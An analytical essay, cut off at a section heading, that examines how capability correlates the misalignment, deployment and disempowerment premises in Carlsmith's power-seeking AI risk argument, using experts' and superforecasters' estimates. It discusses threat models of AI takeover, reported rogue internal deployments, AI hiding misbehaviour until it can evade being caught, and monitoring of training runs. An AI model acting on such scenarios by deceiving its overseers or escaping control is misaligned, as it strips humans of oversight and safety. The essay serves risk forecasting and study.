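Recent release decisions show that caution increases with capability. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that Anthropic had discovered by March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. In April it announced Project Glasswing to try to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. It later showed similar caution by offering Mythos to approved organizations and Fable to everyone. But Anthropic did still release Fable, and the model's safeguards mainly prevent people from misusing it. They would do less against a model with bad goals of its own.

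Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, and that some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This is direct evidence that worry within the same companies increases with capability. It doesn't show what their executives will decide, or what other developers will do once they reach the same capability level.

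Keeping a model internal also doesn't fully prevent deployment, which Carlsmith defines as moving a system from development and testing into a position of real-world influence. A model that writes a company's code and runs its research has some of that influence before any customer can use it. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing. The study assessed what agents could plausibly do during one period, so it doesn't provide a failure rate for stronger agents. But it does mean forecasters shouldn't count a model as undeployed just because it isn't for sale.

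The deployment curve is therefore harder to predict than the misalignment curve. Usefulness, convincing test results and the greater harm a strong system can do once it fails all raise it. Regulation and fear could outweigh these factors at the highest capability levels, but only if they cover internal use and constrain the least careful developers.

### How the two premises overlap

Carlsmith's misalignment premise contains part of the deployment decision. It compares aligned systems only with misaligned systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy", because an obviously dangerous and useless system would not compete with a safe one. How attractive a system looks depends on its usefulness, its behavior in tests and the penalties for failure, which also influence whether someone deploys it.

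Carlsmith's estimates reflect this connection. In his three-premise version, he lowers the probability of the misalignment premise from 40% to 35%. Alignment is no easier in that version, but he explains that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

The overlap makes the two premises correlated even at a fixed level of capability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned systems with useful capabilities. If it is, there is a two-thirds chance that the misaligned systems look attractive. The misalignment premise then has a probability of 40%. Suppose also that misaligned systems cause the damage in the deployment premise 80% of the time if they look attractive and 10% of the time if they don't.

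If the misalignment premise is true, the systems look attractive, so the probability of the deployment premise should be 80%, and the joint probability of the two premises is 32%. A forecaster who forgets this might average over attractive and unattractive systems and write 57%, which gives a joint probability of 23%. This counts people's reluctance to deploy dangerous systems twice, once in each premise.

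A change in capability therefore raises both curves if it makes misaligned systems look more attractive, and lowers both if it makes people more wary. Either way, this part of the dependence makes the two premises positively correlated. Greater caution at higher capability levels doesn't make them independent, but it changes how they combine with the disempowerment premise.

Suppose that caution grows strongly with capability, but the bands have the same probabilities as before and the averages still match Carlsmith's 40% and 65%.

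| | Low band | Middle band | High band | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the band | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Misalignment premise | 50% | 35% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Deployment premise | 75% | 60% | 47.5% | 65% |

The probability that both premises are true is 27.2%, slightly more than the 26% from multiplying their averages. But most of that probability is now in the low band, where systems are least able to take over. If the probability of disempowerment is still 10%, 60% and 85% in the three bands, the probability that all three premises are true is only 7.5%, compared with 10.4% from multiplying the averages. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the overall risk estimate falls from 5.1% to 3.7%.

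## Disempowerment as capability rises

In the worked examples so far, the disempowerment premise has the steepest of the three curves, rising from 10% for systems that barely qualify as APS to 85% for vastly superhuman ones. A steep curve is plausible because disempowering humanity takes much more capability than qualifying as APS. A system can qualify by beating the best people at one group of powerful tasks, but to disempower humanity, AI systems have to beat governments, armies and companies that have AI of their own.

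### From beating experts to beating institutions

Carlsmith lists what an AI might use to try to gain power: hacking, computing power, money, automated factories and weapons, human helpers, political influence, new technology, and the capacity for destruction. Keeping all this secret would also help, but could be difficult. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and a new weapon may require laboratories, workers and repeated experiments.

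One of these abilities might be enough to do a trillion dollars of damage, but a permanent takeover probably requires several. Suppose a takeover has five stages, and a system has the same chance of success at each, independent of the others.

| Chance of success at one stage | Chance of success at all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

Raising the chance of passing each stage from 50% to 95% multiplies the chance of a takeover by about 25. The increase would be smaller if systems could retry a failed stage or reach the same end by another route.

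Evidence from 2026 suggests that the risk of disempowerment starts low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The risks could have been low because the models were well behaved, because they were too weak to do much harm, or both.

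Carlsmith told Soares that stories of total victory "get harder to tell" if the AI lacks nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking ability, and relies instead on persuasion, economic productivity or captured conventional weapons. Soares replied that abilities such as nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking are easily enough to support his argument. Both therefore connect disempowerment with a few extreme abilities that a system just above the threshold might not have.

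### How wide is the damage band?

Some AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't take over. Their range of capability can be called the damage band, and its width is a central disagreement in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

Soares thinks the band is narrow. His argument starts with a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to defeat everyone else. He believes an AI mainly needs very good thinking to get one, since an internet connection is enough to get money anonymously and hire people for physical work such as making RNA. He also thinks the results of thinking improve in jumps. An AI that has worked out 90% of how its nanomachines would behave doesn't get 90% of their effect. Soares says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

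Carlsmith was not sure about the nanomachines. He pointed out that although there is a sharp difference between flying and not flying, the first airplanes in 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. An AI that could "almost" build nanotechnology might likewise do some impressive things first. Soares agreed, but said they would still fall far short of a decisive act. Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing.

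Soares concludes from these jumps, and from his expectation of rapid progress, that AI would rarely stop inside the band. He adds that a trillion dollars isn't a huge sum these days and that he would accept ten trillion as the test. Carlsmith had been considering revising premise 5 on this point, to allow for more correlation between the two outcomes. Soares's quick estimate for premise 5 is 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, though he has a more capable class of systems in mind.

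A simple model connects these figures to the width of the band. Suppose that misaligned systems do the damage if their capability C is above a lower level *l*, and take over if it is above an upper level *u*. The probability of premise 5 is then P(C ≥ u | C ≥ l). If capability above the lower level follows an exponential distribution, this equals

e^(−w/μ)

where *w* is the width of the band and μ is the average distance by which the systems exceed the lower level. Carlsmith's 40% implies a band 0.92 times as wide as μ, and Soares's 95% implies one only 0.05 times as wide. For a forecaster who expects an average of five doublings beyond the lower level, those widths are about 4.6 doublings and a quarter of a doubling.

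A narrow band makes premise 5 more likely once the damage has happened, but it doesn't always raise the total risk. Under Carlsmith's 2021 credences, if the misalignment premise is true, there is a 26% chance of damage that leads to disempowerment, a 39% chance of damage that humanity survives, and a 35% chance of no such damage. Narrowing the band shrinks the 39%, and the total risk rises only if some of that probability shifts to disempowerment rather than to no such damage.

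| Why the band disappears | Deployment premise | Disempowerment premise | All six premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't (Carlsmith's credences) | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Takeover takes less capability than he thought | 65% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Great damage takes more capability than he thought | 26% | 100% | 5.1% |

In the last row, the weaker systems do no great harm, so the probability of premise 4, the deployment premise, falls by exactly enough to cancel the rise in premise 5. A forecaster who raises premise 5 because of the correlation therefore has to decide whether to lower premise 4. Soares's argument mostly supports the middle row, since he thinks takeover needs little more than good thinking. If Carlsmith had raised premise 5 from 40% to 60% and left premise 4 unchanged, his total would have risen to 7.7%.

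Premises 4 and 5 can't be independent even if the band is wide. A takeover would itself do more than a trillion dollars of damage, so premise 5 is hardly ever true without premise 4.

### Warning shots

Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct in comparatively weak systems. These range from an AI lying to its developers to a disaster that kills millions. A large warning shot requires a system inside the damage band, so how long AI stays in that band affects whether the world gets one.

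Suppose that systems in the band cause a survivable disaster once every two years on average, at random times, and that governments and companies need two years to respond effectively.

| Time that AI spends in the band | Chance of at least one disaster | Chance of one with two years left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | 95% | 86% |
| Three years | 78% | 39% |
| One year | 39% | 0% |
| A weekend | 0.3% | 0% |

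Faster progress has the same effect as a narrower band. If AI improves twice as fast, it spends three years in the band instead of six, and the chance of a timely warning falls by more than half.

Soares doubts that a warning would help much. He described the coronavirus as a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and predicted that it wouldn't lead the world to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defend that research, he argued, whereas AI has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith called this example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that changed how countries treated nuclear power.

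Carlsmith described a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before humans regain control, perhaps by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He can easily imagine research bans afterward, and countries threatening to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that this disaster might change minds, but he expects it not to happen because it requires such a narrow range of capability. Their apparent disagreement about politics is therefore partly a disagreement about how wide that range is.

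However, a wide band doesn't guarantee warnings. Carlsmith notes that an AI that understands enough to see the benefits of power may also understand enough to predict that people would catch it. Systems might then pass through most of the band without misbehaving openly, even if progress were gradual. He also thinks people may respond badly to the warnings they do get. Punishing a system for lying might only teach it to avoid lies that people detect, and some developers may decide that the profit is worth the risk. He points out that climate change is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

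OpenAI called the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. By October it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models, according to its post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued the company over the attack. But OpenAI and its rivals kept releasing stronger models that autumn. This looks more like Soares's prediction than Carlsmith's, though it is weak evidence about how people would respond to a real catastrophe, because the attack caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage.

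### If the defenders improve too

The case for a steep curve assumes that the opposition stays about the same while misaligned systems improve. But if those systems were much stronger, banks, armies and security companies would probably have much stronger AI too. Carlsmith says a hacking AI should be measured against the "evolving cybersecurity defenses of its own time". If both sides improve together, success depends on the gap between them, and absolute capability may have little effect.

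Let *a* be the capability of the misaligned systems and *d* that of the defenders, and suppose that the probability of disempowerment is

1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

If the defenders start two units ahead, the probability of disempowerment is 12%. How it changes as capability rises depends on how much the defenders gain for each unit that the misaligned systems gain.

| Defenders' gain per unit | At the start | After 3 units | After 6 units |
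|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 73% | 98% |
| Half a unit | 12% | 38% | 73% |
| One unit | 12% | 12% | 12% |

In the last row, learning that AI is far above the capability threshold doesn't change a forecaster's probability for premise 5, so capability can't correlate that premise with the other two. This is probably the best argument for the optimistic view, because it allows for huge differences in capability above the threshold but makes them irrelevant to the outcome.

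Carlsmith gives reasons to expect strong defenders. Defenders might have AI tools that make no plans of their own, specialized agents, agents with short-term goals, and more general systems that behave well in at least some settings. Misaligned systems might also get in each other's way. But several things could stop the defenders from keeping up.

*The defenders' AI may be misaligned too.* Premise 5 is conditional on the misalignment premise, so a forecaster who imagines defenders with plenty of trustworthy AI has forgotten that condition. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also ran most of science and the economy, even if those systems had arrived gradually.

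Suppose the defenders lose three units if they don't have trustworthy AI, which raises the probability of disempowerment from 12% to 73%. If they have trustworthy AI in 80% of all futures, the average probability is 24%. If they have it in only half of the futures where the misalignment premise is true, the correct figure for premise 5 is 43%. This correlation is present at every level of capability, so a flat curve doesn't remove it.

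Defenders could use weaker systems that they do trust. Carlsmith calls the extra expense or lost performance an "alignment tax", and only careful developers would accept it.

*One developer may be far ahead.* If its strongest systems are misaligned, defenders have to rely on the weaker systems its rivals have built. The gap in capability is the length of the lead multiplied by the speed of progress, so a lead of a few months might not matter much when progress is slow but could matter a lot when it is fast.

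*Defense may depend on things that AI doesn't speed up.* An AI system might find a weakness in a power grid within minutes, while the repair has to wait for scheduled maintenance, funding or a new law.

*Some technologies may favor the attacker.* Carlsmith asked Soares whether he was picturing a single AI that could kill everyone even while the rest of the world scaled up its own AI and tried to defend itself. Soares thought it clear that intelligence alone could give an AI that kind of advantage. The nanomachines he describes would spread silently into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Defenders with equally good AI would still have to detect them in time and protect people everywhere. If Soares is right about such weapons, the curve rises even when the two sides are equally capable.

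### Leads, pace and repairs in 2026

There is now some evidence about whether defenders keep up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR thinks AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

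At double speed, a six-month lead is equivalent to a one-year lead at the old speed. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, it is equivalent to a lead of about eight to eighteen months.

The estimate has some weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. But Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

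Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labor it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten because good ideas get harder to find, and says that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

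She compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Regulators and most defenders are outside, and though their work may speed up too, a public consultation or a court case doesn't go ten times faster because Anthropic's researchers do. Soares told Carlsmith that once AI contributes significantly to AI progress, the world is already in the "endgame". He thought this feedback might determine whether the endgame lasts three months or three years, but he put more weight on how well prepared people are when it begins.

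Other developers may not be accelerating at the same rate. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The next month, the head of the lab called AI's help in building its successors a significant factor in the lab's improved position (Faridi, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The company may have changed quickly, or the two statements may be about different things.

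The difference affects the size of leads. If one developer doubles its pace and another stays at the old pace, the faster one pulls ahead each year by what used to be a year's progress. If both speed up equally, the lead stays the same in months, but each month represents more progress.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so defenders have access to AI at least as capable as the best of these. The best are only some months behind the leading public models. In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on a hacking test, according to The Next Web. Its predecessor had scored 33%, and the score rose even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the new model's training. A bank or a small government can therefore get strong AI without depending on a leading developer, but so can a careless or malicious user.

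The most important capability gap may be between the leading companies' internal models and their public ones. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they have released. If one of those models escaped, most defenders would have weaker AI than the attacker and couldn't measure how much weaker.

Software security provides the most direct comparison between attack and defense, because finding a flaw helps both sides while fixing it helps only defenders. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but if that share stays constant, doubling the number of recorded flaws doubles the number exploited.

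Repairs of software flaws have sped up in some places. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. But repairs lag badly among the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of those found by AI, which VulnCheck reviewed and Infosecurity Magazine reported on in November. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that the software's maintainers knew about, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

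Some of the other flaws may have had fixes that nobody recorded, and many may be hard to exploit. But a misaligned system with similar skill could find the same flaws without waiting for anyone to publish them. At least in software, AI is getting better at finding flaws faster than defenders are getting better at fixing them. That is closer to the row where defenders gain half a unit for each unit attackers gain than to the row where they keep pace. In the half-unit row, the probability of disempowerment still rises from 12% to 73%.

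## What forecasters' numbers show about correlation

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report and 21 superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment have given their own probabilities for some or all of his premises. The product estimate depends on how the premises correlate across possible futures. If the people who give a high probability to the misalignment premise also give a high one to the disempowerment premise, that is a correlation across people, which can exist without a correlation across futures, and vice versa.

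### Across people and across futures

Suppose Ann gives the misalignment and disempowerment premises 80% each, and Ben gives them 20% each. Neither thinks capability makes any difference above the threshold. Their answers are perfectly correlated across people, but each of them is right to multiply their own two probabilities, which gives 64% for Ann and 4% for Ben.

If all forecasters accept the earlier three-band example, in which stronger systems are both more often misaligned and harder to stop, they will all give the same probabilities. There is then no correlation across forecasters, even though the premises are strongly correlated across possible futures.

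Correlation across futures comes from how the world works. *What are the odds?* (2025) uses the example of precautions against Covid. If these tend to fail together, they do so regardless of the mood of a country's citizens.

Correlation across people may come from temperament alone. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A general tendency toward pessimism is a simpler explanation for this than a shared cause, though some participants may have expected AI to help people make bioweapons. The participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,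 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months without materially changing each other's views.

### What the reviewers answered

Carlsmith's reviewers were mostly philosophers and people who work on AI risk. Ten of the twelve gave a number for each of premises 3 to 5. Soares used the three-premise version instead, and one anonymous reviewer gave no figure for misalignment.

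| Reviewer | Misalignment premise | Deployment premise | Disempowerment premise | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
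| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *5%* |

A rank correlation sorts the same people by their answers to each of two questions and measures how similar the two orders are. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It suits these answers because an extreme number, such as Thorstad's 0.1%, counts only as the lowest in its column.

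The next table gives the rank correlations for the ten reviewers, and the lowest and highest values when any one reviewer is left out. The last column gives the same calculation for the 20 superforecasters who gave numerical answers to all three questions in September 2022, before they saw each other's forecasts.

| Pair of premises | Ten reviewers | With one reviewer left out | Twenty superforecasters |
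|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and disempowerment | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Misalignment and deployment | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.51 | −0.30 |
| Deployment and disempowerment | 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.76 | 0.11 |

Among the reviewers, only the correlation between misalignment and disempowerment is hard to attribute to chance. If ten people's answers to two questions were unrelated, the rank correlation would fall outside ±0.65 only about one time in twenty. The other two correlations depend heavily on the anonymous engineer, who thought alignment would probably be hard but that people would almost certainly catch the problem before it did great damage. Without the engineer, the correlation between misalignment and deployment rises from 0.10 to 0.51, and that between deployment and disempowerment rises from 0.37 to 0.76.

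The strong correlation largely disappears among the superforecasters. With 20 people, chance alone would produce a correlation outside ±0.45 about one time in twenty, and all three correlations fall within that range. One superforecaster gave 100% to the misalignment premise and 0.001% to the deployment premise, an even more extreme version of the engineer's view.

The difference may come from who was in each group. The reviewers included both committed skeptics and people who had worried about AI risk for years, and mixing two camps produces a strong correlation even if the answers within each camp are unrelated. Whatever the reason, correlations that change this much depending on who is asked are poor evidence about the premises.

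A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong examined the correlation between each pair of the six premises in the reviewers' answers. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each were independently as likely to be positive as negative, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

The post advises readers to put almost no trust in this figure. The 15 correlations come from the same few people, so they aren't independent. The probability of getting this result by pure chance is also not the probability that chance explains it. Finally, the post questions whether the result would have been included if it had pointed the other way.

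The post also fills in numbers that Soares didn't give, splitting one of his 95% answers evenly between premises 2 and 3 and the other among premises 4 to 6. This puts him above 97% on each of these premises, higher than nearly everyone else, which pushes the correlations upward. Adding him to the ten reviewers raises the correlation between misalignment and deployment from 0.10 to 0.32.

### When disagreement between people matters

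Correlation across reviewers can still affect the estimate of a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. For that reader, each reviewer's estimates are a possible description of the world, as each capability band was earlier, and the truth of one premise is evidence about which description is right.

Suppose a reader accepts premises 1 and 2 and trusts the ten reviewers equally. The reviewers' answers average 50% for misalignment, 61% for deployment and 55% for disempowerment, and the product of these averages is 17.0%. Multiplying each reviewer's three numbers and then averaging the products gives 21.8%. The second figure is correct for this reader, because if APS systems turned out to be misaligned and did a trillion dollars of damage, the reader should trust Kokotajlo more and Thorstad less, which would raise the probability of disempowerment from 55% to 68%.

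This assumes that each reviewer's answers should be kept together, perhaps because they follow from one theory of how AI works. If they mostly reflect temperament, a pessimist who turns out to be right about misalignment isn't much more likely to be right about disempowerment. The reader could then reasonably combine one person's answer on misalignment with another's on disempowerment, which brings the average back to 17.0%.

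Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimates the risk by combining different people's answers to the separate premises. His best estimate is about 1.6%, but he mainly argues that an average can mislead when the inputs vary by orders of magnitude. Most combinations contain at least one very low number, so most possible worlds in his model have a low risk, and a few dangerous ones raise the average. He thinks the risk in our world is more likely than not below 3%.

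A commenter on the essay pointed out that scrambling the answers removes errors if the links between one person's answers are mostly reasoning mistakes, but loses information if those links reflect the structure of the problem. Bates accepted that the inputs are probably correlated in reality, but knew of no strong theoretical argument for any particular link. The response curves provide one. If misalignment and disempowerment both become more likely with capability, a model that combines a high value for one with a low value for the other will often describe an unlikely world.

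### The superforecasters' two totals

A better test would compare the product of people's estimates for the separate premises with their direct estimate of the overall probability. Neglecting correlation might make the product too low. The superforecasters' numbers, at least the final ones, seem to show this. Good Judgment collected individual answers in September 2022, then let the superforecasters question one another on a shared platform before a last round in May 2023. More superforecasters joined during the process.

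| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' medians, September 2022 | Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Misalignment | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Deployment | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Product of the six* | *5.1%* | *0.9%* | *0.2%* |
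| *Overall probability given* | *5%* | *0.3%* | *1%* |

By May 2023, the superforecasters' median overall answer was about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. They would have produced this kind of gap if they had ignored what the earlier premises implied when judging each one, but had taken the connections into account when judging the total.

The gap is weak evidence because it was reversed in September, when the overall median was 0.3%, below the product of 0.9%. It seems unlikely that the same group overestimated the links between premises in one round and underestimated them in the next.

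Taking medians can create such gaps by itself. Suppose three people each judge two premises. The first gives them 80% and 20%, the second 20% and 80%, and the third 20% and 20%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median product is 16%. The median answer for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. The gap is fourfold even though all three people multiplied correctly and overlooked nothing.

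Individual answers avoid this problem. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of their six answers differed significantly from the total they would otherwise have given, and in which direction. Of the 18 who gave a numerical total in September 2022, 13 gave one equal or nearly equal to that product. The same is true of nine of the ten reviewers. Most of the published totals are therefore just the result of the multiplication, so they can't be used to check it.

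Four superforecasters gave totals that clearly differed from the product of their premise probabilities, three higher and one lower. (The remaining total combines two sets of answers, so the comparison isn't meaningful.) Among the reviewers, Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Soares's six answers multiply to 69%, below the 77% he got from three premises, and he took this as a sign that he had not fully allowed for the connections between the premises. Five of these six people therefore put the total above their own six-premise product. This is what we would expect if they had neglected correlation in their premise answers, but six people is a very small sample, and both Kokotajlo and Soares already suspected that multiplying many steps gives answers that are too low.

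Correlation also can't explain the two largest gaps. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but their stated total was 15%. They also gave only a 10% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, so the probability of all six premises can't exceed 10%, however strongly they are correlated. Another gave 5% to disempowerment and 6% to the final premise, which limits the total to 0.3%, but gave a total of 5%. These two people may have been counting other routes to catastrophe or read the later questions as asking for unconditional probabilities. Either mistake would look like neglected correlation to someone who saw only the totals.

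### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky saw the multiple-stage fallacy in Kaufman's cryonics estimate. According to the explainer *multiple stage fallacy*, a person can get a low probability for almost any proposition, including true ones, by dividing it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies the charge to Carlsmith and explains how it could apply even to a careful forecaster. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%, so an argument with *n* steps gets a probability near 1 in 2^n, regardless of its subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mainly reflects the number of steps Carlsmith chose.

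The ten reviewers used the same six premises, but their products range from 0.00002% to 44%, so the number of steps doesn't determine the answer. Some reviewers were clearly willing to give extreme answers, so the format doesn't force anyone to 1.6%. It could still lower the estimates of people with moderate views, and a forecaster who believes that the earlier premises make the later ones nearly certain has to be willing to write 95% for those.

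Carlsmith replies that some arguments really are conjunctive, meaning that several things all have to happen. His example is the prediction that on New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives a tiny answer, which is correct. An argument should be divided into as many parts as it really has. He thinks the case for AI catastrophe has at least three: advanced AI arrives, aligning it is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons, so he doesn't accept that using three premises lengthens the argument artificially.

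Soares agrees that arguments differ in this way, but thinks Carlsmith made the wrong outcome depend on several conditions. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. Soares suggests also trying a version in which survival needs several things, for example at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give only a 22.5% chance of survival.

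Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. Humanity might manage with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Adding up alternatives has its own version of the fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a person can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. With six independent routes, the chance of at least one is 26% if each has a 5% chance and 74% if each has a 20% chance.

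So the number of steps doesn't show whether an estimate is too low or too high. What matters is how the premises are connected.

### Does capability escape Carlsmith's reply?

Carlsmith's other reply is that the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds, just as a mathematical problem doesn't become harder because the government is incompetent. He therefore looks to people's beliefs for a link between the premises, such as greater trust in Yudkowsky's judgment.

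The LessWrong post suggests other links of this kind. A person who expects many things to change abruptly will probably think that alignment could fail suddenly as AI improves and that AI could suddenly gain a decisive advantage. That person gives high probabilities to both misalignment and disempowerment, the pair with the strongest correlation among the reviewers. A person who thinks commercial incentives usually outweigh caution will give high probabilities to both incentives and deployment.

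The post also points out that people usually make these estimates because somebody else thinks the risk is high. Each premise that comes true is then evidence for that person's view of the world, even if the forecaster can't reproduce the reasoning behind it. The post compares the forecaster to a trader who loses money on a different stock on each of three days. By the fourth day, the trader should be warier of betting against the market on any stock, despite learning nothing new about the next company.

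Unlike these candidates, capability is a property of the AI systems themselves, so its effects don't depend on forecasters' opinions. The ability to predict how people will react helps a system both pass safety tests it should fail and outmaneuver the people who try to shut it down.

Carlsmith's reply treats the difficulty of alignment as fixed, which is why it seems convincing. But the misalignment premise is about the APS systems people will be able to build, and alignment may be easy for systems that barely qualify as APS and hard for vastly superhuman ones. If so, the difficulty developers face depends on how far AI has advanced, as does the balance of power between AI and humans. If alignment is about equally hard at every level above the threshold, the reply also succeeds for capability, because greater capability then doesn't make misalignment more likely.

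The product estimate should include both links in the world and links in people's beliefs, but the two need different evidence. Researchers can learn from experiments and incidents whether stronger systems are harder to align, but they can't easily use them to work out how much more people should trust Yudkowsky about politics if he is right about alignment.

The superforecasters' answers are slight evidence that they think capability above the threshold matters. In May 2023 they gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. If every AGI counts as an APS system, AGI exists in only about half of the futures that meet the threshold. Assuming AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200. Their overall risk estimate of 1% by 2070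 rises to 1.25% if APS systems are feasible, so their estimate for AGI, the more demanding class, is nearly five times as high.

Some of that difference must come from the extra 130 years, and some may come from the wording of the questions. Carlsmith wonders whether the two definitions differ enough to justify 80% for one and 40% for the other. But if a modest part of the difference reflects capability, the superforecasters should not use the same probability of disempowerment for every future with APS systems. Premise 5 is conditional on misalignment and a trillion dollars of damage, and in futures that meet those conditions, the probability of AGI may be considerably higher than half.

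## Ways to include capability in the estimate

A forecaster who thinks capability still matters above the threshold can allow for it by raising the threshold or splitting the range above it into bands, treating capability as an explicit variable, adding a premise about the common cause, or using fewer premises. The earlier three-band example is a convenient test because the correct total risk is known to be 9.1%. Multiplying the averages gave 5.1%.

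| Method | Probabilities needed for premises 3 to 5 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the averages | 3 | 5.1% |
| Raise the threshold to exclude the low band | 3 | 8.3% |
| Use two bands: the low band and everything above it | 6 | 8.5% |
| Estimate each premise at all three levels | 9 | 9.1% |
| Add a premise that AI becomes vastly superhuman | 6 | 7.6% |
| Judge premises 4 and 5 together | 2 | 6.1% |

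The comparison flatters the method with three levels, since the invented example has exactly three. Real capability would also vary within each band.

### A higher threshold, or more than one

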